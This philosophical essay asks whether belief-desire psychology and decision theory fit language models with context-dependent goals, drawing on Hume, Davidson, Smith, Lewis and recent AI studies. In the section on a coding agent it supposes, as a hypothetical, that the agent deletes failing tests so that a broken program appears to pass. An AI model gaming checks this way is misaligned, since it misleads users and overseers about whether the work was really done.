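# Whether the Belief-Desire Model of Agency Applies to Language Models with Context-Dependent Goals

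## How one language model can seem to have many goals

The belief-desire model of agency explains an agent's actions by what it believes and what it wants. For example, Maria walks to the station because she wants to be in Leeds by noon and believes the 10:15 train will get her there. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, represents beliefs as probabilities and desires as utilities. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, fit this pattern awkwardly because the same model can seem to want quite different things depending on the text it is given. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a system has desires at all.

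Suppose three people each start a conversation with the same model. One asks it to win a game of chess, another to write a poem, and the third to haggle over a used bicycle.

General-purpose language models play chess against each other on Game Arena, a public platform that Google DeepMind runs with the data-science site Kaggle. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the models write out reasoning about king safety, pawn structure and piece mobility as they play. A spectator would naturally say that they are trying to win. The platform also hosts Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles, in which a model tries to expose the liars when it plays a villager and to deceive the other players when it plays a werewolf.

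In the poetry conversation, the model seems to be aiming for a rhyme. Given a first line that ends in "stayed", it may end the second on "laid". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traced how this happens inside several models. They begin the second line with little planning. From about halfway through, internal signals that mark the approaching end of a line become active and cause the models to carry forward the rhyme sound from the end of the first line. A reader of the finished couplet would suppose that the rhyme had been the aim from the first word. The term *apparent goal* will therefore mean what a system's behaviour looks aimed at, whether or not the system has a desire.

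In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded belongings on behalf of 69 employees. In one exchange, Claude Opus 4.5 acted for both parties. The seller's agent asked about $75 for a ten-year-old folding bike, the buyer's agent offered $55, the seller's agent proposed $65, and the buyer's agent accepted. The two agents had different instructions, each based on an interview with the employee it represented. Some runs of the market gave part of the staff a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The same abilities therefore raised or lowered prices depending on which side Opus represented. But employees who told their agents to bargain aggressively got no better prices, once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set at the start.

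### What stays the same and what changes

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, which is a word or piece of a word. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) writes this as a conditional distribution, p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), which is the probability of the next token xᵢ given all the tokens before it. The model's *weights* are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it computes these probabilities. Developers set the weights during training and ordinarily don't change them afterwards, so the chess player, the poet and the haggler all run on the same weights.

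To generate text, software picks one token at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Because of this process, called *sampling*, two identical requests can produce different poems, and such a difference is not evidence of a different aim.

The *context* is all the text the model receives before it produces its next output, including the user's messages and the model's own earlier output. It often begins with a *system prompt*, which contains standing instructions from whoever built the application and which the user may never see. Apart from randomness in sampling, only the context differs between the three conversations.

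A language model can learn during a conversation even though its weights are fixed. After seeing two or three worked examples of an unfamiliar task, it will often do the next one better. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) make this point in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* in reply to the objection that a system with frozen weights cannot change its mind. The new information is in the context and in the computation that the context triggers.

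The goals a language model seems to have depend so much on context partly because of *pretraining*, the first stage of training. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous amount of existing text and adjust its weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Many people wrote that text, and they disagreed with each other and wrote for different purposes. Working out what sort of author is writing a document therefore helps the model predict how it will continue.

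Andreas built a small-scale version of this situation using an imaginary encyclopedia in which each article had a single author. A third of the authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed a different set, and the remaining third believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 of these articles without labelling their authors. Of the articles the trained model produced, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only the authors who believed everything. The output as a whole was full of contradictions and did not reflect any single coherent set of beliefs. Yet when Andreas fixed the network's starting state to the average state for articles by the first kind of author, 89% of what it generated came from that kind of author's beliefs.

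That experiment concerned beliefs and a toy world, but Andreas also gives examples from a much larger model, a version of GPT-3. In one, Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat correctly predicted they would fall at the same rate. It wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first when the prompt said Pat had never seen the demonstration, and then explained why Pat was wrong.

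The second stage is *post-training*, in which people or other AI systems rate the model's responses and developers adjust the weights to make highly rated responses more likely. This turns a predictor of text into something that answers questions and follows instructions. It also gives the model a default character, the helpful assistant, which appears in many contexts. The model's behavior still depends on context, because a good response is a move when the prompt is a chess position and a poem when the prompt asks for one.

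### What it would mean for the belief-desire model to apply

A *belief* is a state that is meant to fit the world, and its bearer gives it up when the evidence goes against it. A *desire* disposes its bearer to make the world fit it. The *bearer* is the entity that has the belief or desire, and with a language model we also have to ask what that entity is. A *goal* is the outcome that an agent with a desire tries to bring about. A *preference* is an attitude that ranks one option above another, such as tea above coffee. A *utility function* represents a set of preferences by assigning higher numbers to outcomes that rank higher.

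Beliefs and desires explain action only as a pair. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defines each in terms of the other. A desire for something is a tendency to do whatever would help bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and a belief is a tendency to do whatever would help satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. We therefore cannot tell from a change in behaviour alone whether a person's beliefs or desires have changed. Someone who carries an umbrella on Monday and leaves it at home on Tuesday may want to stay dry just as much on both days, but have seen a different forecast.

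With these terms in hand, "the belief-desire model applies to this system" can still mean three things.

It can mean that beliefs and desires *represent* the behaviour: some assignment of them fits the choices that the system made. Economists make this kind of claim when they fit a utility function to data. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, had language models play games in which one player decides how to divide a sum with another. Most models chose equal splits. The researchers fitted a utility function due to the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which a player values money but dislikes unequal outcomes. For a player who keeps a share x of the total, where x is at least one half, the function is

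U = x − β(2x − 1)

Here 2x − 1 is how much more the divider gets than the other player, and β is how much the divider minds being ahead. Keeping a little more adds to the first term and subtracts 2β times as much through the second, so a player with β above one half does best to split equally and a player with β below one half does best to keep everything. Equal splits therefore imply a high β, and Cook and colleagues estimated a stronger aversion to inequality in the models than experiments usually find in people. They also found that rewording the prompt to mask the social setting could shift the models towards taking more for themselves, so a β that fits the choices made under one wording may not fit those made under another.

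A more demanding claim is that beliefs and desires *predict* a system's behaviour, so that an observer who infers them from some situations can tell what it will do in new ones. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder 2026) tested this for belief by inferring a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and using it to predict the model's responses to new prompts. The predictions for highly capable models were good enough that Smolin and Wilder call the description useful, and predictability broadly rose with capability. They did not run the corresponding test on desires. According to *interpretationism*, a view that goes back to the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs and desires just when attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough, and there is nothing more to having them.

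*Representationalism*, which Goldstein and Levinstein associate with Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, is stricter. On this view, the belief-desire model applies to a system only if it has inner representations that play the causal roles of belief and desire. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) illustrates the difference with a user who mentions a personal detail that the chatbot brings up later. An interpretationist might be content to say that the chatbot formed a belief and used it. A representationalist could agree, but would also want to find an internal state with that content and show that it helped produce the later reply.

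These senses do not always coincide in practice. *Do LLMs have desires*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an experiment in which seven models first chose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes. Their choices were *coherent*, meaning that a utility function could represent them. For instance, a model that chose A over B and B over C would also choose A over C. The experimenters then told the models that doing well in a writing competition would bring about a certain outcome, which the models had ranked either high or low. *Do LLMs have desires* found no reliable gain in quality for high-ranked outcomes in any of four writing tasks, although telling the models to try harder did improve their work. So a utility function represented the models' choices but did not predict how well they wrote. Similarly, anyone can predict much of what a chess program will do by supposing that it wants to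 win, without knowing whether any part of the program plays the role of a desire.

### The argument against applying it

Murray Shanahan and colleagues observed that a small change in a prompt's wording can greatly change a language model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by many means. Goldstein and Levinstein are open to the idea that language models have minds, but they regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to that idea.

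1. Belief-desire explanation needs desires that are fixed enough for an observer to find them in one situation and use them in another.
2. A language model's apparent goals change with its context.
3. No change in its beliefs, and no fixed further goal, explains those changes.
4. No smaller bearer within the system has fixed desires.
5. So the belief-desire model does not apply to language models.

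Premise 1 is based on how people ordinarily use desires to explain actions. For example, a host who learns at lunch that a guest wants to avoid meat takes that desire into account when planning dinner. The premise would be false if a desire could properly explain an action even though it lasted no longer than the action and an observer could infer nothing from it about any other occasion.

Premise 2 would be false if measurements showed that the goals a model appears to pursue stay much the same across contexts, and that only superficial features of its behaviour change.

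Premise 3 would be false if one lasting goal, combined with different beliefs about the situation, explained all the different behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein mention pleasing the user as a possible goal of this kind. The checkmate, the rhyme and the cheaper bicycle would then all be ways of pleasing the user.

Premise 4 is about virtual instances and personas rather than the model as a whole. A *virtual instance* is the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever hardware does the computing. A *persona* is a recognisable character, with its own apparent beliefs and goals, that the model produces in a context. The premise would be false if some virtual instance or persona kept its desires for as long as it existed. Goldstein and Levinstein sketch such a reply with almost the same cases as those above. In their version, the instance that plays chess wants to win and has no interest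 in poetry, and the instance that wrote poetry the day before is a separate agent.

Only the four premises support step 5, and what it denies depends on the sense of "applies". If the term concerns representation, step 5 would mean that no assignment of beliefs and desires fits the language model's choices across contexts. If it concerns prediction, step 5 would mean that assignments that fit the language model's choices in one context would not help predict its choices in another. If it concerns inner roles, step 5 would mean that nothing in the system functions as a desire.

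## Hume's division of motivation into belief and desire

According to premise 1, belief-desire explanation requires desires that an observer can identify in one situation and use to explain behavior in another. The model goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, but neither Hume nor the twentieth-century philosophers who developed it required desires to persist from one situation to another.

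In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up an account to learn what sum will settle a debt, but the total matters only because the merchant wants to pay. Reasoning also shows us what causes what, but learning that one thing causes another would not move us if we cared about neither. Hume's best-known sentence on the subject is "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". His passions include what philosophers now call desires. The modern *Humean theory of motivation* is the view that action needs both a belief and a desire, and that no belief motivates alone.

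Hume thought that a passion does not represent anything, so it cannot be true or false, but it can depend on a false belief. For example, someone may long for a fruit they believe is delicious, then stop longing for it when a friend convinces them that it isn't. Hume also observed that some passions are so calm that people know them mainly by their effects and mistake them for reason. A desire can therefore involve little feeling, so we can ask whether language models have desires in Hume's sense without first settling whether they have feelings.

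Donald Davidson gave the theory its best-known modern form in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first essay in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). In this account, a reason for acting consists of a *pro attitude* towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that the action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include moral views and social conventions as well as wants and urges. For example, a gardener who pulls up weeds has a pro attitude towards actions that make the lawn beautiful and believes that weeding is one of them.

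Davidson added that the belief and desire must cause the action. A driver who is approaching a turn and knows he ought to signal has a reason to raise his arm. But if he raises it, he may be waving to a friend. The need to signal is his reason for raising it only if he does so because of that need. The same distinction applies to language models. Claude's offers for the folding bike fitted a desire for a low price, but that does not show that anything like such a desire produced them.

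### Smith's argument from goals

Hume's case depends on an eighteenth-century psychology of passions. Michael Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) defends the theory without that psychology. His argument is about *motivating reasons*, the psychological states that explain an action, whether or not they justify it.

1. Anyone who has a motivating reason has, among other things, a goal.
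2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to have a desire.

It follows that anyone with a motivating reason has a desire.

Premises 2 and 3 use the idea of *direction of fit*, which is whether a state should change to match the world or the world should change to match it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the idea with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the man buys margarine and both lists say butter. The detective should correct the detective's list, but the shopper should go back for the butter. A belief is like the detective's list and a desire is like the shopper's. (Philosophers disagree about which direction to call "mind-to-world". *Desires, Motives, and Reasons* uses "world-to-mind" for beliefs, and many others use it for desires, so it is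 safer to say which side has to change.)

Premise 3 looks too strong, because hopes and wishes are also states that the world must fit, and a person can wish for something without being disposed to do anything about it. Smith responded by restating the theory in terms of pro attitudes, Davidson's broader term. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, then it is trivial that every action has a desire behind it. *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation* similarly objects that someone who acts on a sense of what the situation requires, and finds no desire on looking inward, would still have one by definition. Under so loose a definition, a language model would have a desire for every word it produced.

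Smith gives a more informative account of direction of fit, based on what happens to each state when an agent perceives a mismatch. For any claim *p*, such as "the window is shut", a belief that *p* tends to disappear when the agent perceives that *p* is false, while a desire that *p* tends to endure and disposes the agent to bring *p* about. Someone who sees that the window is open stops believing that it is shut, but if they want it shut, they still want that and get up to close it.

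### A coding agent that keeps working

Suppose a user tells a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, to make a project's tests pass. The agent rewrites a function, reports that it has fixed the bug, and runs the tests, but three of them fail.

Here *p* is "the tests pass". Before the run, the agent was in a state that worked like a belief that *p*, since it reported success and was ready to finish. That state disappears when the results enter the context, and the agent writes that three tests are failing. It then reads the error messages and tries another fix. If the cause is a missing library, it installs the library. So a state that disposes the agent to make *p* true has survived the perception that *p* is false. By Smith's test, that state is a desire that the tests pass, and the one that disappeared was a belief that they passed.

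Smith defines a desire by what its bearer is disposed to do and places no limit on what sustains the disposition. A model's desire could therefore depend on the user's instruction staying in the context, where the model processes it again every time it produces a token. A sceptic might object that only the instruction has lasted. But a forgetful person can also stick to a task by glancing at a note, and we would not usually deny that they want to finish it.

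The agent's desire is harder to identify exactly. Suppose the agent deletes the three failing tests, so that the remaining tests pass but the program is as broken as before. That suggests a desire for a clean test report rather than for working software, but one run is not enough to be sure. We would need to know what the agent would do if it could not delete tests, or if the tests passed while the program still crashed. Even a desire that lasts ten minutes therefore consists partly in what the agent would do in situations that never arise.

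The next day the user opens a new conversation with the same model and asks for a poem. Nothing in the new context disposes the model to repair the program. This is consistent with Smith's claim that a desire tends to endure when its bearer perceives that it is unsatisfied. The goal persisted through every failed test in the first conversation, and it is absent from the second because nobody gave it to the model there.

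Smith's test has exceptions. A football supporter may stop wanting the title once the team has no chance of winning it, and a stubborn person may keep believing something they can see is false. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) starts from a standard objection to Smith's analysis and argues for understanding direction of fit in terms of norms. On such a view, a belief that does not match the world ought to change, whether or not it tends to. So an agent that kept announcing success after three failures could still have a belief about the tests, though a defective one.

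### How long a desire has to last

Davidson's pro attitudes range from lifelong traits, such as a love of children, to "the most passing fancy that prompts a unique action". The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had explained boasting from vanity by a general law that whenever the vain man finds a chance to win admiration, he does whatever he thinks will win it. Davidson noted that critics had objected that a man may boast from vanity just once. For Davidson, the man's wanting admiration on that occasion and thinking boasting would get it are enough to explain the boast.

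Desires do need to be general in another way. If someone wants to turn on the light, any of an indefinitely large number of actions would satisfy the want, as Davidson put it, not just one particular movement of the finger at one particular instant. The coding agent's goal is general in this way, because many different edits would achieve it. A program that could make only one edit, and made it whether or not the tests were failing, would not have a goal of this kind.

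So the Humean theory supports premise 1 if "another situation" means another obstacle to the same goal, since a desire has to be able to guide its bearer around obstacles. It doesn't support the premise if the phrase means another conversation. The host in the earlier example could use what they learned at lunch again at dinner because people's tastes in food usually last. But a guest who wanted to avoid meat only at lunch would also have acted on a desire.

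Hume held that calm passions prevail on some occasions and violent ones on others, depending on a person's character and present mood. He thought this variation explained the difficulty of "deciding concerning the actions and resolutions of men", but he did not conclude that changeable people have no passions. An interpretationist, for whom having a desire depends on how well attributing it predicts behavior, may require more regularity than Hume did.

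But Shanahan's observation about small changes in wording remains a problem even for short-lived desires. If the coding agent would have abandoned the tests because the user wrote "please" or left out a comma, its disposition to make them pass was very fragile. Switching from programming to poetry because a user asks for a poem does not show this fragility.

Neil Sinhababu defends a Humean theory that also addresses where new desires come from. It is stronger than Smith's, and holds that reasoning can change a person's desires only if it starts from a desire they already have. The agent's desire to install a library fits this well, because it comes from the desire to make the tests pass. That desire might in turn come from a lasting desire to do what users ask. But some desires, such as hunger, don't come from reasoning, and a goal that a prompt brings about might not either. The Humean theory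 allows a prompted goal to arise in either way, and premise 3 of the argument against applying the model depends on which way it does.

### Whether information can motivate by itself

Hume's division also implies that beliefs and desires are separate. According to *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004), Hume held that even in a perfectly rational person, no belief requires a corresponding desire and no desire requires a corresponding belief. This might seem to rule out applying the belief-desire model to language models, which can get both their information and their aims from a single text.

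Suppose a railway company runs a chatbot with this system prompt: "Help passengers get where they are going. The 10:15 to Leeds is not running." The first sentence supplies an aim and the second a fact. Hume's claim is about states of mind, however, and one text can produce two states, as when a manager's message tells an employee both what to do and what has happened. We can test whether the chatbot's states are separate by changing one sentence at a time. If the second sentence now says that the 10:15 is running, the chatbot should recommend it, with the same aim as before. If the first sentence now tells the chatbot to sell as many first-class tickets as possible, its answers about which trains are running should stay the same. A chatbot that passed both tests would be behaving as though it had a belief and a desire that could change independently.

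Smith's argument did not end the dispute over whether belief and desire are always separate. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply in the same volume of *Mind*, argued that Smith had missed the central issue and not settled it in the Humeans' favour. Several philosophers have held that a belief can motivate without any independent desire.

In 1970 Thomas Nagel distinguished *unmotivated* desires, such as hunger, from *motivated* ones, which people arrive at by deliberation. Philippa Foot, who endorsed Nagel's argument, gave the example of a man who goes shopping today because he will otherwise be hungry tomorrow. Nagel would say that the man wants to avoid being hungry tomorrow, but that this follows from his having been moved to act by the thought of tomorrow's hunger. The desire need not have been one of the causes of his action. John McDowell calls such desires "consequential",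 meaning that we ascribe them to someone because we already think that person acted for a certain reason.

In *A Niggle at Nagel*, Charles Pigden denies that this defeats the Humean. He argues that at most it refutes one bad argument for Humeanism, and only if our ordinary notion of desire is not the notion of a cause. Davidson's point about injuries helps show why that condition matters. Calling an injury a burn implies that heat caused it, and the heat is still a real cause even though we can infer it from the word "burn". Similarly, we may be able to infer a desire from a purposeful action because desires cause purposeful actions.

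On Nagel's view, the news about the 10:15 and a passenger's message about a wedding in Leeds could together be enough to explain why the chatbot looks for another route. We can test this by giving the same text to a model that has been pretrained but not post-trained. That model might continue with more announcements, or with an angry reply from another passenger, because such text often continues that way. If so, the information alone does not explain the helpful answer, and something that post-training added to the weights made a difference.

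An anti-Humean could accept this and still deny that what post-training added is a desire. Drawing conclusions from premises requires a disposition to do so, but that disposition is not another premise. Likewise, a disposition to be moved by a belief may not be a desire. The coding agent example suggests a way to decide. If what post-training added makes the chatbot look for a bus when there are no trains, and a taxi when there are no buses, then the addition does what Smith says a desire does.

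McDowell's own example is the virtuous person. *Virtuous Construal* (Vigani, 2019) describes his idea that virtue resembles perception, in that the virtuous person sees a situation in a distinctive way, which explains how they act. Seeing it this way *silences* some considerations, so they do not operate as reasons at all. A virtuous person who sees that a friend is in trouble does not weigh the friend's need against the party they will miss. McDowell holds that nobody could see the situation as the virtuous person does and see no reason to act.

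A Humean can explain the same facts in terms of desire. In *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons*, Sinhababu (2016) compares the virtuous person's sensitivity to moral reasons with a hungry person's sensitivity to food. On this account, desire directs both people's attention.

Both accounts can describe a model playing Werewolf. When one player accuses another, the accusation is a clue to a villager and may be a threat to a werewolf. On a view like McDowell's, the model's role changes how it takes the accusation, and this leads to its next move without a separate aim. On Sinhababu's view, the role gives the model an aim, which makes parts of the conversation stand out. We could show the same transcript to a model playing a villager and a model playing a werewolf, and ask each who accused whom. If they gave the same answers and then made opposite moves, neutral information would not have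 determined what they did. But this would not settle the dispute, because McDowell could reply that a list of accusations leaves out what the two models see differently.

### States that are both beliefs and desires

Some philosophers suggest that a single state, usually called a *besire*, can be both a belief and a desire. The belief that one ought to help a stranger might be an example, if having that belief includes being moved to help.

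Smith's test seems to rule out besires about a single proposition, since no state can tend both to vanish and to endure when its bearer perceives that *p* is false. But a besire can be about two things. It might vanish on evidence that helping is wrong, and endure when its bearer perceives that nobody has helped yet. However, people seem able to have the belief without the desire, which counts against besires. A depressed person may still judge that they ought to help but no longer feel any inclination to. *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation* gives the example of a rich person who sincerely believes that a fair redistribution of wealth would be good but wants to keep their money.

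Simpler creatures may have states like this. When a honeybee dances to show where nectar is, another bee picks up a representation that both locates the nectar and guides its flight. The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls such states "pushmi-pullyu" representations and thinks we don't need to attribute a separate belief and desire to the second bee.

A language model's next-token probabilities resemble both beliefs and desires in some ways. Pretraining changes the probabilities to match the training text, as the detective corrects the list, and sampling then produces new text to match the probabilities. But a next-token prediction on its own is a poor candidate for a desire, because if a user replaces the predicted word, the model ordinarily just predicts what follows from the new one. A desire in Smith's sense would have to last longer than one token and bring the text back towards its goal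 after an interruption, as the coding agent does when a test fails.

### Lewis's proof against desire as belief

Perhaps wanting something is just believing that it would be good. David Lewis's *Desire as belief* (1999, first published in 1988) begins with a philosophy department choosing between two job candidates. Neiss is your affable old friend. Meane is quite the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe this would be good, all things considered. An anti-Humean says that your belief has overcome your desire. Lewis, defending Hume, replies that you had a "cold" desire to hire the best candidate as well as a "warm" one to work with your friend.

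Lewis then turned one version of the anti-Humean view into an equation:

V(A) = C(Å)

V(A) is how much a rational agent wants A to be true. Å, pronounced "A-halo", is the claim that A would be good, and C(Å) is the agent's degree of belief in that claim, from 0 to 1. V has to be on the same scale for V(A) and C(Å) to be comparable.

The 1988 proof that this cannot hold in general takes some algebra. Lewis later called it "needlessly complicated" and published a shorter one, which Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, restate. In outline:

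1. Learning that A is true should not change how much an agent wants A. In the decision theory that Lewis used, V(A) is an average over the different ways in which A could be true, weighted by how probable each would be given A. Learning A leaves those weights alone.
2. The equation must hold both before and after the agent learns A. Afterwards, the agent's belief in Å is C(Å | A), its probability given A. Since V(A) has not changed, C(Å | A) must equal C(Å). In other words, the truth of A can be no evidence about whether A is good.
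3. New information can break this equality. Suppose the agent gives a probability of ¼ to each of the four combinations of A or not-A with Å or not-Å. Then C(Å) and C(Å | A) are both ½. Now the agent learns that A and Å are not both true. Three combinations remain, with a probability of ⅓ each, so C(Å) is ⅓ but C(Å | A) is 0.
4. According to the equation, V(A) is now ⅓, and it would fall to 0 if the agent learned A. That contradicts step 1.

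Bradley and List reply that step 1 is implausible in exactly the cases where the contradiction arises. If A is evidence about whether A is good, learning A should be able to change how much an agent wants it. Their example is an athlete who is good at the high jump but poor at the 100 metres, and so would like all-round athletic ability to depend more on jumping. If the athlete learned that they were going to run a fast 100 metres, they might prefer the opposite. Bradley and List show that the equation and step 1 can both hold when A is not evidence about its own goodness.

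Hájek and Pettit instead question the proof's assumption that Å stays the same claim while the agent's beliefs change. If "good" means something like "what I approve of", its content can change with the agent's state of mind, and the equation can still hold. Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy, because for almost any agent one can find some claim with the right probability and call it Å. Hájek and Pettit answer that several established ethical theories give principled reasons for "good" or "right" to depend on the agent's state.

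The proof supports Hume less than Lewis hoped. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argued that neither side needs the equation, and *Desire Expectation Invariance* argues that a Humean could even accept it. The proof also concerns ideally rational agents. *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* suggests that an anti-Humean might avoid its conclusion for that reason, and a language model may not revise its probabilities as the proof requires.

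Suppose the railway adds a sentence to its prompt: "It is good to refund passengers whose trains did not run." This sentence gives the chatbot information about what is good and, apparently, an aim. If the chatbot's tendency to offer refunds always matched its confidence that refunds were good, Lewis's equation would describe the chatbot. An ideally rational chatbot could not keep to the equation through every change in its evidence if "good" kept one meaning and step 1 held. But Hájek and Pettit's reply suits language models well, because "good" might mean good by the railway's policy in this conversation and good for the werewolves in a game of Werewolf. Lewis's complaint also applies, because an observer who chose a new meaning for "good" after seeing each response could make the equation fit any model. The observer therefore has to work out what "good" means from the context before seeing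 what the model does.

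## Utility-based agents and the assumption of stable goals

Maria's belief about the 10:15 and her wish to be in Leeds explain why she walks to the station, but not why she would choose a train that is late one day in five over a more expensive coach that always arrives on time. That choice depends on how likely she thinks a delay is and how much she minds one, and decision theory expresses both as numbers. A *utility-based agent* chooses the action with the highest *expected utility*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The theorems that justify using these numbers do not require an agent to keep its goals for any length of time, although writers on advanced AI have often pictured a utility-based agent with a single, permanent utility function.

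### How preferences become numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with three holidays. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Any three numbers in the right order represent that much, so 10, 9 and 0 do as well as 10, 1 and 0. To find out how far apart the holidays are, we offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam. We then vary the chance of Cardiff until the traveller does not mind which they get. Suppose this happens at ¾. If we give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, then

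u(Bangkok) = ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = ¾

This number affects other choices. Suppose one lottery gives a 40% chance of Cardiff and another a 50% chance of Bangkok, and both otherwise give Amsterdam. Their expected utilities are 0.4 and 0.375, so the traveller should take the first.

The calculation takes for granted that the traveller values a lottery at its expected utility. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent's preferences allow this. They used four axioms:

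- *Completeness*: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: an agent that likes Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, likes Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam.
- *Continuity*: if Bangkok ranks between the other two, a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam is better than Bangkok when the chance of Cardiff is close enough to 1, and worse when it is close enough to 0.
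- *Independence*: an agent that prefers Cardiff to Bangkok also prefers a 50% chance of Cardiff to a 50% chance of Bangkok, as long as the other 50% brings the same thing in both lotteries. The same goes for any other chance above zero.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Only the zero point and the unit of that function are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. We could give the three holidays utilities of 1, 4 and 5 instead, since 4 is three quarters of the way from 1 to 5.

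Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have stated probabilities, so the theorem measures only desire. Frank Ramsey had shown in 1926 how to measure both desire and belief. He began with a claim that the agent does not care about in itself and thinks is equally likely to be true or false, and used it in place of a fair coin to measure utilities. He could then use those utilities to measure the agent's other degrees of belief. Suppose our traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a ticket that gives Cardiff if it rains tomorrow and Amsterdam if it doesn't. Bangkok has a utility of ¾, so the traveller's degree of belief in rain must be ¾.

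Leonard Savage turned this idea into a theorem in 1954. In his framework, an act assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world, and an agent has preferences between acts. If those preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, they determine a single probability function and a utility function. He also assumes that a consequence is worth the same in every state. Carrying an umbrella seems to violate this assumption, because an umbrella is worth more in the rain. We therefore have to describe the consequence more fully, as staying dry or as carrying a useless object. A prompt raises the same difficulty. If checkmate is valuable after one prompt and worthless after another, then "checkmate" does not fully describe a consequence.

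Richard Jeffrey dropped the division into acts, states and consequences. In his theory, which Lewis used in the proof about desire as belief, an agent has both a degree of belief in a claim and a degree of desire that it be true. The theory loses some precision because, as Steele and Stefánsson (2020) note in *Notes to Decision Theory*, an agent's preferences do not determine a single probability function. Two observers could therefore agree on all of a language model's preferences and still attribute different beliefs to it.

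### What the theorems leave open

Each theorem is about one preference relation, held at one time, over options that each have one description. The axioms don't require preferences to stay the same over time, so a traveller who prefers Cardiff in March and Amsterdam in April can satisfy them in both months, with a different utility function in each. The same is true of a model that ranks chess positions in one conversation and rhymes in another.

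An observer who uses utilities measured in March to predict choices in April has to assume that the ranking hasn't changed. Even measuring the utilities requires a weaker version of this assumption, because finding the ¾ takes several questions, asked one after another. The theorem itself doesn't assume stability, but three other assumptions bring it in when somebody measures a utility function or uses one to predict choices.

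The agent must rank options the same way regardless of which other options are available or how the options are described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a buyer who notices speed when comparing cars A and B, safety when comparing B and C, and beauty when comparing A and C. This buyer may prefer B to A, C to B and A to C, which violates transitivity. Broome would answer that the comparison should affect the ranking only if it changes what the buyer gets, in which case that change belongs in the description of the option. But if an observer may always add to the description, every pattern of behaviour maximises some utility function, and the observer can never find a violation. We therefore need to decide in advance which differences count. Most people would say that "90% lean" and "10% fat" describe the same mince, and that a shopper who buys it only under the first label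 shows a *framing effect*, a change in choice caused by describing the same options differently. It is harder to say whether dividing money in a game with the social setting masked, as in the experiments of Cook and colleagues, is the same option as dividing it with another player in view.

The ranking must also stay the same over time. Economists have defended this assumption on methodological grounds. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that "tastes neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone.

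Stigler and Becker's best example is a person who listens to more and more good music. They explain the increase by a growth in skill, where most people would say that the person's taste for music has grown. They write the person's utility as U(M, Z), where M is the amount of music appreciation and Z is everything else. Appreciation takes time and skill, and past listening builds the skill. An experienced listener gets more appreciation out of an hour, so each unit takes less time and the person consumes more of it, even though the function U has not changed. Heroin works the other way, because past use reduces the euphoria that each dose produces. Each unit of euphoria then takes more heroin, so users get less euphoria, but they may still take more heroin if they are unwilling to give up much euphoria.

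Stigler and Becker admitted that nobody could prove their hypothesis directly, and asked readers to judge it by its results. They kept tastes fixed because a change of taste can explain anything, and they called such explanations "a convenient crutch to lean on when the analysis has bogged down". Explanations based on changes in prices and incomes, by contrast, are constrained by rules, such as the rule that people buy less of a thing when it costs more.

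Saying that a chatbot always wants to please the user explains its behavior in Stigler and Becker's style, by keeping the goal fixed. To do more than redescribe the behavior, the explanation needs independent evidence, such as evidence of what pleases people, to fill the role that prices fill in their explanations. Suppose a chess app tells the model that its opponent is a six-year-old who cries after losing. A model that wanted to please would probably lose on purpose without being told to. If it played its best and won, we could still say that winning was its idea of pleasing a child, but we would then be adjusting the assumed goal to fit the behavior, which is the kind of explanation Stigler and Becker reject.

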